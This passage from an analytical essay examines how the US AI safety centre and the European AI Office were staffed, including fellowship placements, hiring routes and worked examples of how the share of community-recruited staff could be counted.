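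Donors fund some fellowships that place people in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that has received money from Open Philanthropy, supports people with expertise in AI and other technologies while they work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. A fellow can do the same work as a civil servant without being on the agency's payroll.

These arrangements can change the result a good deal in a small office. For example, if an office has 12 civil servants, 4 guest researchers and 4 fellows, and 3 of the civil servants, 1 of the guest researchers and all the fellows are community-recruited, the community-recruited share is 25 per cent of the civil servants but 40 per cent of the whole office. An official who used the payroll to answer a freedom of information request would give the lower figure in good faith.

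Fellows are not necessarily community recruits, either. If accused of letting EA donors place their own people in government, a programme like Horizon's could fairly reply that a donor who has no say in choosing the fellows hasn't recruited them. But that reply doesn't show whether the fellows came through the community, which depends, as with training programmes, on how each of them first came to the subject.

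### The European AI Office

Unlike the American centre, the AI Office helps enforce the EU's AI Act, including the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, lists regulation as the office's first function, followed by standards and international coordination. The office also evaluates general-purpose models for "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable ones. It is part of the Commission's digital department, DG Connect, and had a setup budget of €46.5 million.

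The Commission built the office around DG Connect's existing directorate for AI and digital industry. The directorate's head, Lucilla Sioli, a long-serving Commission official, became the office's first head. In May 2024 the Commission said that the office would employ more than 140 people, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. Only one of the office's five units had AI safety in its name. Others dealt with robotics, innovation and the use of AI for social purposes.

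McAleese counted 50 FTEs at the office in 2025, all of them in non-technical work. The gap between 50 and 140 probably reflects unfilled posts and people whose work he didn't count as safety. Classifying all 50 as non-technical also seems too strict, because the office had advertised in spring 2024 for technology specialists, some of whom were to evaluate models.

The Commission can fill a post in several ways, and each suggests something different about the person who gets it:

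| Route into the office | Typical recruit | New to AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer within the Commission | A permanent official from another unit, or from the directorate that became the AI Office | Only if her earlier work didn't already deal with AI risks |
| Temporary agent | A specialist or manager on a contract that is usually for a fixed period | Depends on the earlier job |
| Contract agent | A specialist who answers a call for applications, as in spring 2024 | Possibly, but a safety researcher can answer the same call |
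| Seconded national expert | An official whose government or public body goes on paying her salary | Often new to the subject, but not to government |

The office is most likely to have found engineers and researchers from outside government through contract posts. These posts are also the easiest way in for someone from an EA group who wants to work on AI policy in Brussels. The technology specialists could therefore be the staff most often recruited through the community or the least often, and we can't tell which from their contract type.

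With limited exceptions, Commission staff must be citizens of EU countries. Most of the older AI safety organisations are in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, so the rule excludes many of their staff. That should lead the AI Office to make more direct hires, though many Europeans have worked in those places and could return.

The two bodies compare as follows:

| | US centre | European AI Office |
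|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 10 FTEs in September 2025 (McAleese); under a third of the UK institute's staff in July 2026 (Transformer) | 50 FTEs in September 2025 (McAleese); more than 140 planned in May 2024 |
| Technical staff | A core team that tests models | Technology specialists, whom McAleese's count leaves out |
| Routes of hiring | Federal jobs, guest researchers and others | Transfers, temporary and contract agents, national experts |
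| Known earlier careers | Four of the first seven leaders from government, two from universities, one from AI safety | First head from the Commission |

### New people or new duties?

Both governments relied heavily on people they already employed to fill senior posts. Kelly, Tabassi, Campbell, Latonero and Sioli all came from government posts, and at least Tabassi and Sioli had been working on AI. Christiano and Burns, the safety specialists whom the US recruited from outside government, were already in the field. Reich, Russell and Fall could more plausibly be called newcomers, but Reich and Russell had studied AI and its effects at their universities, so whether they count depends on how broadly we define safety.

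Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, has its own interest in the field's success, reports that the US centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. NIST's traditional expertise didn't include testing whether chatbots could help with bioweapons, so the centre probably recruited its testers from elsewhere. In 2024, people with that skill were mostly at labs, universities and specialist non-profits, so a newcomer to government could easily be a veteran of AI safety. The AI Office was larger and had more regulatory work, so it had more use for lawyers and career officials with no ties to the older safety community.

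Counting the AI Office's inherited staff only from 2024 would exaggerate how much the field changed. Suppose the field, excluding the office, had 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, and its community-recruited share fell from 80 to 60 per cent. If we add 140 AI Office staff in 2025, none community-recruited, the 2025 share is 53 per cent, a fall of 27 points. But if 80 of the 140 were already doing the same work for the Commission in 2022, they belong in the 2022 total too, which lowers the starting share to 67 per cent and the fall to 14 points.
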